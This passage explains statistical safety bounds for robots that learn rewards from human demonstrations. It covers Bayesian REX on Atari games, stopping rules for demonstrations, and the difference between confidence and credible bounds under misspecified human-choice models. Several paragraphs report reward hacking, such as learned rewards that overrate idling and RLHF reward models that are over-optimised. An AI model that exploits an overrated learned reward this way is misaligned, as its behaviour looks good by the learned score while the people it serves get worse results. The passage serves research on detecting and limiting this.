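A bound can be useful for choosing between policies even if its exact size is hard to interpret. In Brown and Niekum's driving simulator, a car moves faster than the surrounding traffic and has to change lanes to avoid collisions. The demonstration was 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes. Brown and Niekum compared three policies: one that avoids collisions but prefers the right-hand lane, one that changes lanes at random and ignores other cars, and one that tries to hit other cars.

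| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bound from posterior, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranked the safe policy last. That policy spends most of its time in one lane while the demonstrator used all three, and the worst-case weights penalize this difference as if only lanes mattered. Collisions occupy fewer steps, so they change the counts less. The posterior bound accounts for the demonstrator repeatedly steering away from other cars, and it ranked the policies correctly after one demonstration.

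The order of the bounds is more informative than their sizes. The bound is 0.85 for the policy with no collisions and 1.09 for the one with nearly 14, a much smaller difference than a passenger would see. Much of the 0.85 reflects uncertainty about the lanes, since one demonstration cannot rule out that the driver prefers one lane to another.

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid world, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most probable reward function made red only slightly worse, and the best policy for that function crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum then repeatedly changed whichever single action most reduced the value at risk with α = 0.99, until no change reduced it further. The resulting policy avoided the red cells, since they might have been much worse. As with the Seldonian test, the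 engineer should compute the final bound from fresh samples, which here take only computing time to draw.

### Ranked demonstrations in Atari games

Solving the task again for every proposed reward is feasible in a grid world but not in a video game, where it can take hours. Brown and colleagues avoided this with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which learns from rankings of demonstrations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a ranking depends only on the total reward of each recorded game, so Bayesian REX can add up each game's features once and then test new weights with a few multiplications. It drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas the older method needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one.

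Brown and colleagues obtained the 64 features by training a neural network on 12 recorded games. The network learned to predict which of two clips came from the better game, which action the player took between two frames, how much time separated two frames, and what came next. It also learned to reconstruct the picture. They then froze the network and computed a posterior over only the 64 weights in its last layer, so the posterior does not include uncertainty about the features themselves. Partly trained programs played the 12 games, and the games were ranked by their true scores, so the preferences contained no human error.

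Bayesian REX gives a lower bound on a policy's value instead of an upper bound on its loss, because computing the loss would require finding the best policy for every sampled reward. The bound is the fifth percentile of the policy's value under the posterior. Brown and colleagues call this 5 per cent δ, although it corresponds to 1 − α in the earlier algorithm. They make no separate allowance for simulation error.

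They tested the bounds on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score, and on a policy that never does anything. For Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, they added a policy trained on the most probable learned reward. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, the player shoots at enemies.

| Game | Policy | True score | Mean predicted value | Lower bound | Lower bound after further rankings |
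|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 | – |
| Beam Rider | D | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | – |
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout | Trained on learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Seaquest | A | 339 | 24.3 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
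| Seaquest | D | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

The predictions are in units of the learned reward, whose scale is arbitrary, so a true score of 481 can't be compared with a bound of 7.9. These experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, not whether the bounds hold 95 per cent of the time.

In Beam Rider, the lower bound would rightly lead a safety engineer to reject the idle policy, which they would choose if they went by the mean. The idle player survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The sampled rewards give each of those steps about 0.001 on average, which is enough to give idling the highest mean of all the policies. But under some sampled rewards an idle step is slightly bad, and nearly 100,000 of them add up to a very low value.

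In Breakout, the bounds placed one policy too high and another too low. The idle policy never releases the ball and scores nothing, yet its lower bound of 1.0 was above policy A's 0.5. The best player had by far the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues suggest that its bound was low because no demonstration scored above 32, so the rankings gave no evidence that hitting the upper rows of bricks is good. They then added one game from each of these two policies, ranking the best player's above all 12 demonstrations and the idle one below them. With these two examples, the bounds placed both policies correctly.

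Seaquest is the most worrying case. The idle policy had a lower bound of 842.5, over 30 times that of any other policy in the test. Adding one ranked stretch of 3,000 idle steps corrected this, but nothing in the original bound indicated a problem, so somebody first had to suspect that the learned reward might be too high for idling, test this and rank the result.

Long games also made the bounds misleading when a person played. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing had a lower bound of 39.0 because the game lasted longer, while one who shot only at alternate columns of aliens scored 315 and had a lower bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring players had the three highest bounds. In Beam Rider, where all the human games lasted 1,000 steps, the bounds ranked four styles of play correctly,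 including one in which the player moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit anything.

Game length does not explain every error. In another Beam Rider test, all the policies played for 2,000 steps. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 649 points, far fewer than the 2,135 scored by the policy trained on the real score, yet its bound was higher (38.1 versus 19.5). Training had pushed it towards behavior that the learned reward overrates, and the posterior was too narrow to make up for this.

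Brown and colleagues compared their posterior with two common substitutes, dropout and an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network and uses the variation in its output as a measure of uncertainty. It gave the idle policy by far the highest bound in Breakout and Seaquest. The ensemble gave the idle policy the lowest bound in four of the five games, including Seaquest, but sometimes ranked better players below worse ones. It may have done well with idling because each network learns its own features, so disagreement between networks includes some uncertainty about the features, which the Bayesian REX posterior leaves out.

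The paper states that its bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the random walk explores the posterior quickly, and the preferences are accurate. It leaves the problem of detecting missing relevant features to future work.

### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

A robot can also use a bound to decide when it has enough demonstrations. In the method of Trinh and colleagues, the robot receives one demonstration at a time, updates the posterior, and adopts the best policy for the most probable reward function. It then computes an upper bound on the value at risk of the policy's normalised loss, much as Brown and Niekum do. If the bound is at or below the user's threshold, the robot announces that it needs no more demonstrations.

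They tried thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent, with α = 0.95, in a grid world, a driving task, a simulated moon landing and a task of reaching a goal while avoiding lava. For comparison, they used two simpler rules. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other when it agrees with demonstrations the robot has set aside.

In the grid and driving tasks, stopping when the policy no longer changed took few demonstrations, but the robot often stopped with a loss above the threshold. A policy can stay the same just because the last few demonstrations repeated each other. In the same tasks, the new method was nearly always right about whether the loss was below the threshold. Setting demonstrations aside was about as accurate, but the new method needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations.

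The noise test measured how often the robot stopped too early when some demonstrations were suboptimal. This false-positive rate stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until about 30 per cent were. The 20 per cent limit matters more for a hospital, because a robot that stops too early begins work with a bad policy, while stopping too late only wastes the nurses' time.

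Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people from a university campus to teach the grid and driving tasks, with a threshold of 30 per cent. On average, 14 per cent of their demonstrations in the grid world and 8 per cent in the driving task were suboptimal, which is within the range the method had tolerated. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22 and 25 per cent of the states, compared with 45 to 69 per cent under the other rules. Participants gave its final policy average ratings of 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 for how well it matched their intentions. These were the highest average ratings, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

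The method assumes that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, and the study ensured that they did. In the grid world, participants received a set of weights to teach. In the driving task, they chose their own weights, but only for lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. Someone who also disliked frequent lane changes had no way to include that preference. The robot could still have announced that it had seen enough demonstrations, and only a low rating at the end might have hinted at the missing feature. Trinh and colleagues call the assumption strong, though common in research on robots that learn from people, and point to recent progress in aligning a robot's features with a person's.

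A variant of the method measures improvement over an existing policy instead of loss. The robot stops when a lower bound on its percentage improvement passes a target, such as 20 per cent. This suits a ward that already has a safe but slow way of lifting and wants to know whether the new one is better by the nurses' standards. But the percentage is meaningless under any sampled reward that gives the existing policy a value of zero or less.

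### Work since 2025

Trinh and colleagues' rule determines when to stop but not how long that will take. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations for a robot that chooses where to ask for the next one. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means the policy loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the reward posterior. As in Bayesian REX, δ is a share of the posterior probability, not a simulation error.

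The proof first shows that if a policy's total loss is at least ε, there is some state in which its action alone causes a loss of at least (1 − γ)ε. So if the PAC condition fails, there must be a particular state in which the posterior probability of a mistake that large is at least δ divided by the number of states. A Boltzmann-rational expert would choose differently there depending on whether the robot is mistaken, so watching the expert in that state yields at least a fixed amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that much information forever, and the condition must eventually hold.

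The limit is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a 10 by 10 grid world with four actions and β = 4, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition with ε and δ at 0.1 after about 50 demonstrated actions. The theorem is useful because it shows that the process ends even when demonstrations are noisy, though it assumes β is known.

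Bajgar and colleagues also examine an older way of choosing questions, which Trinh and colleagues used to reduce the number of demonstrated states by about 13 per cent. The robot asks about the starting state from which the value at risk of its loss is highest. Suppose it must choose between +2 and −2, and then between +10 and −10, without knowing which action gives which reward. The loss from the first state includes possible mistakes at both choices, so if γ is high enough the robot asks about the first, although the second matters five times as much. In the experiments, the older rule still did about as well as the new ones when the robot could start anywhere, but it fell behind when there were only two possible starting states.

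Other recent work uses Bayesian reward learning without bounding the loss of a whole policy. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk from the places people avoid in videos and maps it across a scene for a robot's planner. For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) adds a Bayesian model of hidden factors to the Bradley-Terry model to make the learned reward less sensitive to superficial qualities such as answer length. The paper reports that this substantially reduces over-optimisation, in which a model's learned reward keeps rising while its answers get no better. A similar problem arose in the Atari games, where the learned reward favoured long games.

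*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) comes closer to a lower bound. A language model writes several answers, and a learned reward model picks the one it scores highest. The more answers there are, the more likely it is that one scores well only because the reward model overrates it. The method subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers to try to keep the adjusted scores at or below the true reward. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, so an overrated answer that looks typical can still win.

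## Two meanings of "95 per cent confident"

The ward example has produced two figures of 95 per cent. The figure for the sensor scores is the share of repeated data sets in which the bound would hold, so that bound is a confidence bound. The figure the robot calculated after two slow lifts is a degree of belief about one nurse, given a prior and a human-choice model, so its bound is a credible bound. The two kinds of bound can differ widely on the same data, and a manager who sees only "95 per cent" cannot tell which kind came with the robot.

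### A property of the procedure

Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, attached the probability to the procedure that produces an interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) restates his definition: in repeated sampling, a 95 per cent procedure produces intervals that contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, whatever the true value is. The true value stays fixed, while the data and the interval change from sample to sample. Once a sample is drawn, its interval either contains the true value or does not. Neyman asked whether one could then give that interval a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, and answered "obviously in the negative".

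Morey and colleagues illustrate the point with a lost submersible, 10 metres long, whose rescue hatch is at its midpoint. Two air bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Each is equally likely to surface on either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them contains the hatch half the time, which makes it a 50 per cent confidence interval. Suppose the bubbles surface 9 metres apart. No bubble can surface more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch must lie between them, even though the interval's confidence level is only 50 per cent. When the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent credible interval that treats every hatch position as equally likely beforehand covers the middle half of the positions that the bubbles allow, so it contains the hatch half the time at every spacing.

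The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports this misreading in every population researchers have studied, including highly educated people with long experience.

Confidence bounds are most useful to somebody who makes many decisions. Suppose a regulator approves 1,000 robots a year, each for a different task and each with a valid 95 per cent confidence bound. On average, no more than 50 of those bounds will be false, whatever the patients and nurses in each place want. Bayarri and Berger (2003), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, note that Neyman had in mind repetition across different real problems rather than imaginary repetitions of a single one. Neyman (1977) describes with amusement a published exchange in which an authority on subjective statistics calls confidence intervals discredited, and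 a practising statistician replies that they exactly meet certain needs of applied work.

### A frequency guarantee computed from a posterior

Papers on inferred rewards often mix the two meanings. Brown and colleagues define the problem that Bayesian REX should solve as finding a lower bound ĝ such that

Pr( g(π, R\*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g(π, R\*) is the policy's performance under the demonstrator's true reward R\*, and D is the set of demonstrations. Read with R\* fixed and D varying, this is a confidence guarantee of the same form as the Seldonian one. The algorithm then returns the δ-quantile of performance over reward functions drawn from the posterior, which is a credible bound. In general, that quantile does not satisfy the formula for every fixed R\*.

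Brown and Niekum's bound contains both kinds of probability. Their δ is a confidence level in Neyman's sense, because one can repeat the sampling any number of times while the value at risk it estimates stays the same. Their α is a share of the posterior. Brown and Niekum call the result a 95 per cent confidence bound on the value at risk, which is accurate, but a hurried reader may take it for a 95 per cent confidence bound on the loss.

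Credible bounds do have a frequency guarantee of their own. Suppose that nature draws the true reward R from the prior, and that a person with that reward then produces the demonstrations D according to the likelihood. Let π_D be the policy that the robot adopts after seeing D, and B(D) the 95 per cent credible bound on its loss. Then

P( loss(π_D, R) ≤ B(D) ) = E[ P( loss(π_D, R) ≤ B(D) | D ) ] ≥ 0.95

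Once D is known, the policy and the bound are fixed, and R follows the posterior. The algorithm chose B(D) to make the inner probability at least 0.95 for every D, so the average over D is also at least 0.95.

The robot may use the same demonstrations to choose its policy and to compute the bound, whereas the Seldonian test needs fresh data. Reusing the demonstrations is valid because the proof conditions on D, so the bound holds however the policy is chosen from D, even by searching through thousands of candidates. But the proof requires the prior and the likelihood to be right.

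In the ward example, the two candidate rewards start at even odds, β is 5, and the nurse makes two lifts. If both are slow, the robot always lifts slowly and reports a loss of 0. If both are quick, it always lifts quickly and again reports 0. If the lifts differ, either policy has a 50 per cent chance of a 0.30 loss, so the robot reports 0.30. The bound fails only when the nurse twice chooses the lift that is worse by her own standards, which happens with probability 0.182², or 3.3 per cent. The bound therefore holds 96.7 per cent of the time, whichever reward is true.

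That evenness comes from the even prior. Suppose the designers give the gentle reward a 96 per cent prior probability and the robot watches nobody. It will always lift slowly and report a loss of 0. If 96 per cent of wards do care most about gentleness, the bound is right 96 per cent of the time on average, as the proof guarantees. But it is wrong in every ward that cares most about speed.

### What the average hides

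With more realistic uncertainty, the failures are less absolute but still concentrated in particular cases. Let θ measure how much more the nurses in a ward mind a hard grip than the designers expected, so a policy with a hard grip does more harm when θ is larger. The designers' prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The demonstrations provide a single measurement y, equal to θ plus a normal error, also with standard deviation 1. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to study when credible intervals are right.

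The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71. It is centred halfway between the measurement and the prior mean because the two are equally precise. The 95 per cent upper credible bound is therefore y/2 + 1.16. The corresponding confidence bound does not use the prior and equals y + 1.645.

Because y is θ plus the error, the credible bound is at or above θ whenever the error is at least θ − 2.33. This happens with probability Φ(2.33 − θ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

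| True θ | Prior chance of a value this high or higher | Credible bound is right | Confidence bound is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 16% | 91% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 63% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 25% | 95% |

Averaged over the prior, the credible bound is right exactly 95 per cent of the time, but it is almost always right when the harm is ordinary and seldom right when the harm is extreme. In a ward where θ is 3, the typical measurement is 3, which gives a posterior mean of 1.5 and a bound of 2.66, which is too low. Over all the cases in which the bound fails, θ averages about 1.5, and the failures are mostly harms that matter more to people than the designers expected.

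Bayarri and Berger defend average coverage with a different example, 95 per cent intervals for an unknown proportion based on 50 trials. Coverage varies with the true proportion and falls as low as 88.4 per cent, but it rises and falls so quickly that its average over nearby proportions is always close to 95 per cent. They argue that this average describes what a practitioner will experience, because nobody uses an interval on a series of problems with exactly the same true proportion.

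Their argument helps less with the hard grip, because coverage falls steadily as θ rises. Even if wards vary around θ = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the credible bound is right in only about 27 per cent of cases. A ward's θ is also not drawn afresh from a prior each time, since a ward for patients with brittle bones has a high θ every year and for every robot it buys. A manufacturer that sells to all kinds of wards may find that 95 per cent of its bounds are right, while most of the bounds it gives to that one ward are false.

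### When the data outweigh the prior

More evidence reduces the problem. With n independent measurements instead of one, the credible bound is right with probability

Φ( 1.645 √(1 + 1/n) − θ/√n )

For θ = 3, this is 25 per cent with one measurement, 78 per cent with ten, 91 per cent with 100 and 94 per cent with 1,000. The prior has the same weight as one measurement, so it affects the posterior mean less as measurements accumulate.

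The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this result to a wide class of models. As the amount of data grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, with the same spread that this estimate would have over repeated data sets. A 95 per cent credible bound then has close to 95 per cent coverage at the true value, not only on average. In *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, Little (2011) therefore describes large-sample maximum-likelihood inference as a form of large-sample Bayes.

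The standard version of the theorem assumes that the likelihood is correct, has a fixed number of unknowns and varies smoothly with them. The prior must have a density that is continuous and positive at the true value, which must lie in the interior of the permitted range. The data must be able to single out that value, and each new observation must add information about every unknown.

Most of these conditions can fail in reward learning. A linear reward on 64 frozen features has a fixed number of weights, but a neural network trained as a whole may have millions, far more than the number of preferences. When the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, as in Brown and Niekum's method, the set of possible weights has a crease wherever a weight is zero. If the nurses are indifferent to one of the features, its true weight is zero and the smoothness condition fails. A thousand demonstrations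 from the same starting position may also leave the reward of distant states almost unchanged from the prior. If several rewards predict the same behaviour in every state, their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them, however much behaviour is observed. If the model of human choice is wrong, more data can make the posterior settle on a wrong reward.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only describes what happens in the limit, as the number of demonstrations grows. A hospital can't use it to determine whether 20 demonstrations are enough, yet the main attraction of credible bounds is that they are tight with very few.

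### What simulations can check

Engineers can test a credible bound by simulating the process that its proof assumes. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives a general recipe. For reward learning, the engineer draws a reward function from the prior, simulates demonstrations from the likelihood, and runs the inference to get, say, 999 posterior samples. The engineer then computes one number, such as the loss of a given policy, under the true reward and under each sample, and counts how many of the sample values fall below the true value. If the inference is correct, every count from 0 to 999 is equally likely, so a histogram of the counts over many repetitions should be flat. A U-shaped histogram means that the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value falls near their edges too often, while a hump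 in the middle means that they are too wide.

Such a test can find a bug in the code, a random walk that has not run long enough, or a mistake in the algebra. Talts and colleagues state that the test checks only the computation in an analysis and cannot show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Simulating a nurse who chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 5 gives no evidence that real nurses choose that way. The same limit applies to Brown and Niekum's grid-world tests.

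In the hard grip example, the standard simulation draws θ with a standard deviation of 1 and gives 95 per cent coverage. If real wards vary twice as much, the simulation still gives 95 per cent, but the true average coverage is 85 per cent.

The test has gaps even as a check of the computing. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that an algorithm passes if it ignores the data and always returns the prior, as did the robot that watched nobody and relied on a 96 per cent prior. A test spread over the whole prior may also provide little information about the region that matters for the observed data. *Posterior SBC* (2025) addresses this by using the posterior from those data as a new prior, simulating further data, and checking whether the inference is still self-consistent.

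These computational checks matter more as tasks grow, because exact posteriors become impractical to compute. A common shortcut is variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the best-fitting member of a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions. It replaces a long random walk with an optimisation, but the result is often too narrow. Cai and colleagues used it to estimate an average effect across eight schools, a standard textbook problem. They had to make the 95 per cent intervals about 2.4 times wider for them to contain the true average 95 per cent of the time, averaged over the prior.

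In a 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL, their own variational method for inferring rewards, with AVRIL, another variational method, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. They used 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds, with five demonstrations of five steps each from an expert whose β was 2. Their reference was a slower method that samples from the posterior itself. The table shows the share of cells whose true reward lay inside each method's 90 per cent credible interval.

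| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Reference sampler | 89% |
| QVIRL | 90% |
| AVRIL | 52% |

AVRIL is overconfident because it ties the reward posterior to a single estimate of the action values Q\*, ignoring uncertainty about Q\*. A setting controls how tight this tie is. If it is too loose, the method returns the prior, and if it is too tight, the posterior shrinks towards a point. Bajgar and colleagues had already used separate grid worlds to choose the setting that brought AVRIL closest to the reference. A safety bound taken from these intervals would have been false far more often than stated, even with the correct reward features.

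QVIRL's 90 per cent is reassuring, but it doesn't show how good its safety bounds would be. The figure is a count over single cells, while the loss of a policy depends on many cells together, and a bound depends on the tail of the distribution. Bajgar and colleagues also had each method choose a policy to do as well as possible in the worst tenth of its own posterior. They then scored each policy on the worst tenth of the reference posterior, using a scale where 0 is random and 100 is optimal under the true reward. QVIRL's policy scored 50 and the reference method's scored 62. They take this as a sign that QVIRL reproduces the tail less faithfully than the mean.

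Recalibrating an approximate posterior has limits too. Cai and colleagues considered drawing the simulated truths from the posterior instead of the prior, to concentrate on plausible values. In the normal example, this changes a correct posterior with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71 into one with mean 3y/4 and standard deviation 0.61. The new upper bound is right 63 per cent of the time when θ is 3, up from 25, but 91 per cent of the time when θ is 0, down from 99. Its average coverage falls to 90 per cent. They call the result distressing but suggest that the method could work when a model contains many similar groups.

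### Calibrated Bayes

Many statisticians use both kinds of probability. In a compromise he calls calibrated Bayes, Little recommends Bayesian methods for drawing conclusions within a model, and frequency calculations for building and checking the model. He writes that Bayesian inference would clearly win if statisticians knew the true model, but they never do. He traces the compromise partly to Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984). Rubin's applied statistician is "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice", and compares stated probabilities with the frequencies of actual events so that a test can prove the probabilities wrong.

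Bayarri and Berger think that Bayesians should accept this standard. They write that something would be seriously wrong if somebody's 90 per cent credible intervals contained the truth only 70 per cent of the time over a career. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* gives a similar reason for checking coverage, which is that all idealisations, including Bayesian ones, oversimplify.

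A weather forecaster can meet Rubin's standard by counting how often it rains on days with a 90 per cent forecast. A robot's maker cannot do the same for a bound on policy loss, because nobody ever observes the loss, but the maker can observe what people do next. In the ward example, the posterior after two slow lifts gives a 79 per cent probability that the nurse's third lift will also be slow. If nurses who had made two slow lifts made a slow third lift only 60 per cent of the time, the prior or the human-choice model would be wrong.

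Passing that test would be weaker evidence than a forecaster's good record. The robot that leaves an injured shoulder unsupported might predict slow and quick lifts perfectly and still have a large loss, because the test checks predictions of behaviour and the guarantee is about the purpose of that behaviour.

### Acting on a credible bound

Someone who believes the prior has a good reply to the complaint about extreme cases. In the normal example, they give θ ≥ 3 a chance of about 1 in 740 before seeing any data, and they accept low coverage there in exchange for a tighter bound nearly everywhere else. Coverage also averages over measurements that might have occurred, but the decision has to rest on the one that did. If y is −3, the 95 per cent confidence bound is −1.36, but the posterior gives only a 58 per cent probability that θ is below it. This person would think it reckless to treat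 that bound as 95 per cent certain, just as it would be foolish to treat the location of the submersible's hatch as a coin toss when the bubbles are 9 metres apart.

Another argument concerns expected loss. Before any data arrive, a decision rule's expected loss is a weighted average, over all possible data sets, of its expected loss given each one. A rule that minimises the posterior expected loss for every data set therefore minimises this average too, so no other rule has a lower expected loss under the same prior.

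On this view, a credible bound describes what people know about a policy, so even a perfect policy may have a poor bound. In the grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues, the policy that was optimal under the true reward scored 100 under that reward but −4 in the worst tenth of the reference posterior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. Because the optimal policy did not avoid the other cells, where the posterior allowed for bad rewards, someone with only those demonstrations would be right to hesitate before using it.

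The argument works only for a person who holds the prior. A uniform prior such as Brown and Niekum's is a reasonable choice in research, but a hospital, a nurse or a patient may not hold it. A hospital can recompute the bound with its own prior if the manufacturer discloses the calculation. In the normal example, a hospital that is as unsure as the designers, but expects its nurses to mind a hard grip one unit more than they assumed, would add 0.5 to every upper bound.

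## When the model of human choice is wrong

A hospital that disagrees with the manufacturer's prior can replace it, and enough data will usually outweigh even a poor prior. But more data will not correct a wrong model of human choice, because the calculation uses that model to interpret every new choice. The extra data will make the robot more certain, possibly of the wrong reward.

### More choices, same wrong answer

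Suppose a hospital wants to know how much its nurses prefer a gentle lift to a rough one, measured in minutes of delay. The true gap is 2, so they would accept a delay of up to two minutes for the gentle lift. The nurses are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. An engineer repeatedly asks them to choose between a gentle and a rough lift that take equally long, and they choose the gentle one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent.

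But the engineer assumes that β is 5. Nurses that reliable would choose the rough lift once in 22,000 times if the gap were 2, so the engineer concludes from the 12 per cent of rough choices that the nurses hardly mind the rough lift. Under this assumption, the gap that best explains the data is 0.4, because 5 × 0.4 equals 1 × 2. With a flat prior, a typical 95 per cent credible interval for the gap runs from 0.28 to 0.52 after 100 choices and from 0.36 to 0.44 after 1,000.

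Suppose the gentle lift takes one minute longer than the rough one. The robot calculates that gentleness is worth about half a minute at most, chooses the rough lift, and reports a 95 per cent bound of zero on its policy loss. The true loss is one minute per lift. Checking the robot's predictions of the nurses' next choices would not expose the mistake, because a gap of 0.4 with β = 5 predicts those choices perfectly.

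In this example one reward, though the wrong one, reproduces the choices. Often no reward does. The posterior then generally concentrates on the reward whose predictions are closest to the real choices in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves under certain conditions. If P is the true distribution of a choice x and Q the predicted one, the divergence is

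KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

A reward's Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the choices it predicts are from the person's actual choices, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Each new choice multiplies the posterior odds between two rewards by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that choice. The logarithm of this ratio is, on average, the difference between the two rewards' divergences. Over 1,000 choices, the odds therefore shift by a factor of about e^5, or 150, toward a reward whose divergence is lower by 0.005, even if both rewards are wrong.

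Suppose three nurses rank three lifts differently. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each nurse is consistent, but when an engineer pools their answers, two out of three favour A over B, two out of three favour B over C, and two out of three favour C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities under the Bradley-Terry model. The closest fit gives all three lifts the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows around equal scores, which imply that the choice of lift makes no difference. The bound on the loss shrinks towards zero for all three lifts, even though whichever one the robot uses will be one nurse's last choice.

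### Intervals of the wrong width

A credible interval could still be useful if it had the right coverage for the closest reward. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that in large samples the interval has the right centre but generally the wrong width. The assumed likelihood alone sets the posterior's width. How much the estimate varies from one data set to another also depends on how variable the real data are, so the width is only guaranteed to match that variation when the model is right.

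For example, a model may assume that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when the true standard deviation is σ. With n measurements, its 95 per cent credible interval for the mean extends 1.96/√n to either side of the estimate, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean 67 per cent of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the coverage is above 99.9 per cent. More data does not improve any of these figures. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) makes the general point that coverage under a misspecified model can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

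When intervals based on human choices are too narrow, a likely cause is treating one person's repeated answers as independent, the same mistake as counting repeated lifts of one patient separately. If the 1,000 choices between lifts come from 20 nurses who each give the same answer 50 times, an interval as narrow as 0.36 to 0.44 contains even the wrong value of 0.4 only about a fifth of the time.

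The posterior may also fail to concentrate on the closest model at any realistic sample size. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data whose best description was a flat line, and gave flat lines a substantial prior probability. Their models assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half of the points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the line. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted worse. When they instead used a single model with many coefficients, the posterior recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would have needed.

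They trace this to how Bayes' rule scores a posterior. A blend of many bad curves can predict the spread of the data better than any single curve in the family, so the blend gains probability. Their experiments are about regression, not choices, and they do not prove that the failure would persist with unlimited data. Still, a human-choice model with a single β similarly assumes that people are equally reliable everywhere, when a nurse may be nearly faultless at familiar lifts and guess at unfamiliar ones.

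*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves that the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the closest value, even in a misspecified model, if the log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave and the closest value is unique. This result is more reassuring for comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a linear reward is log-concave. The Boltzmann likelihood for demonstrations generally is not, because Q* depends on the best policy, which changes with the weights. Even where the theorem applies, the width of the interval can still be wrong.

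### How far the stated probability can be off

It is possible to limit the damage if the true distribution of the data is close to the assumed one. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The bound is false" is an event. Let Q be the process that the bound's proof assumes, in which the reward comes from the prior and the data from the human-choice model, and let P be the same process with real people supplying the data. If the bound fails with probability at most δ under Q, then

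P(bound fails) ≤ Q(bound fails) + TV(P, Q) ≤ δ + TV(P, Q)

The same argument works for a confidence bound, with the reward held fixed.

Total variation is hard to calculate for a long series of choices, but Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(KL/2), and the divergences of independent choices add up. For n choices that each have a divergence of κ, this gives

P(bound fails) ≤ δ + √(nκ/2)

If κ is 0.001, the extra term is 0.22 after 100 choices and 0.71 after 1,000. A bound with a stated failure rate of 5 per cent could then fail up to 27 per cent of the time after 100 choices and up to 76 per cent after 1,000. To keep the extra term at 0.05, the engineer could use only five choices.

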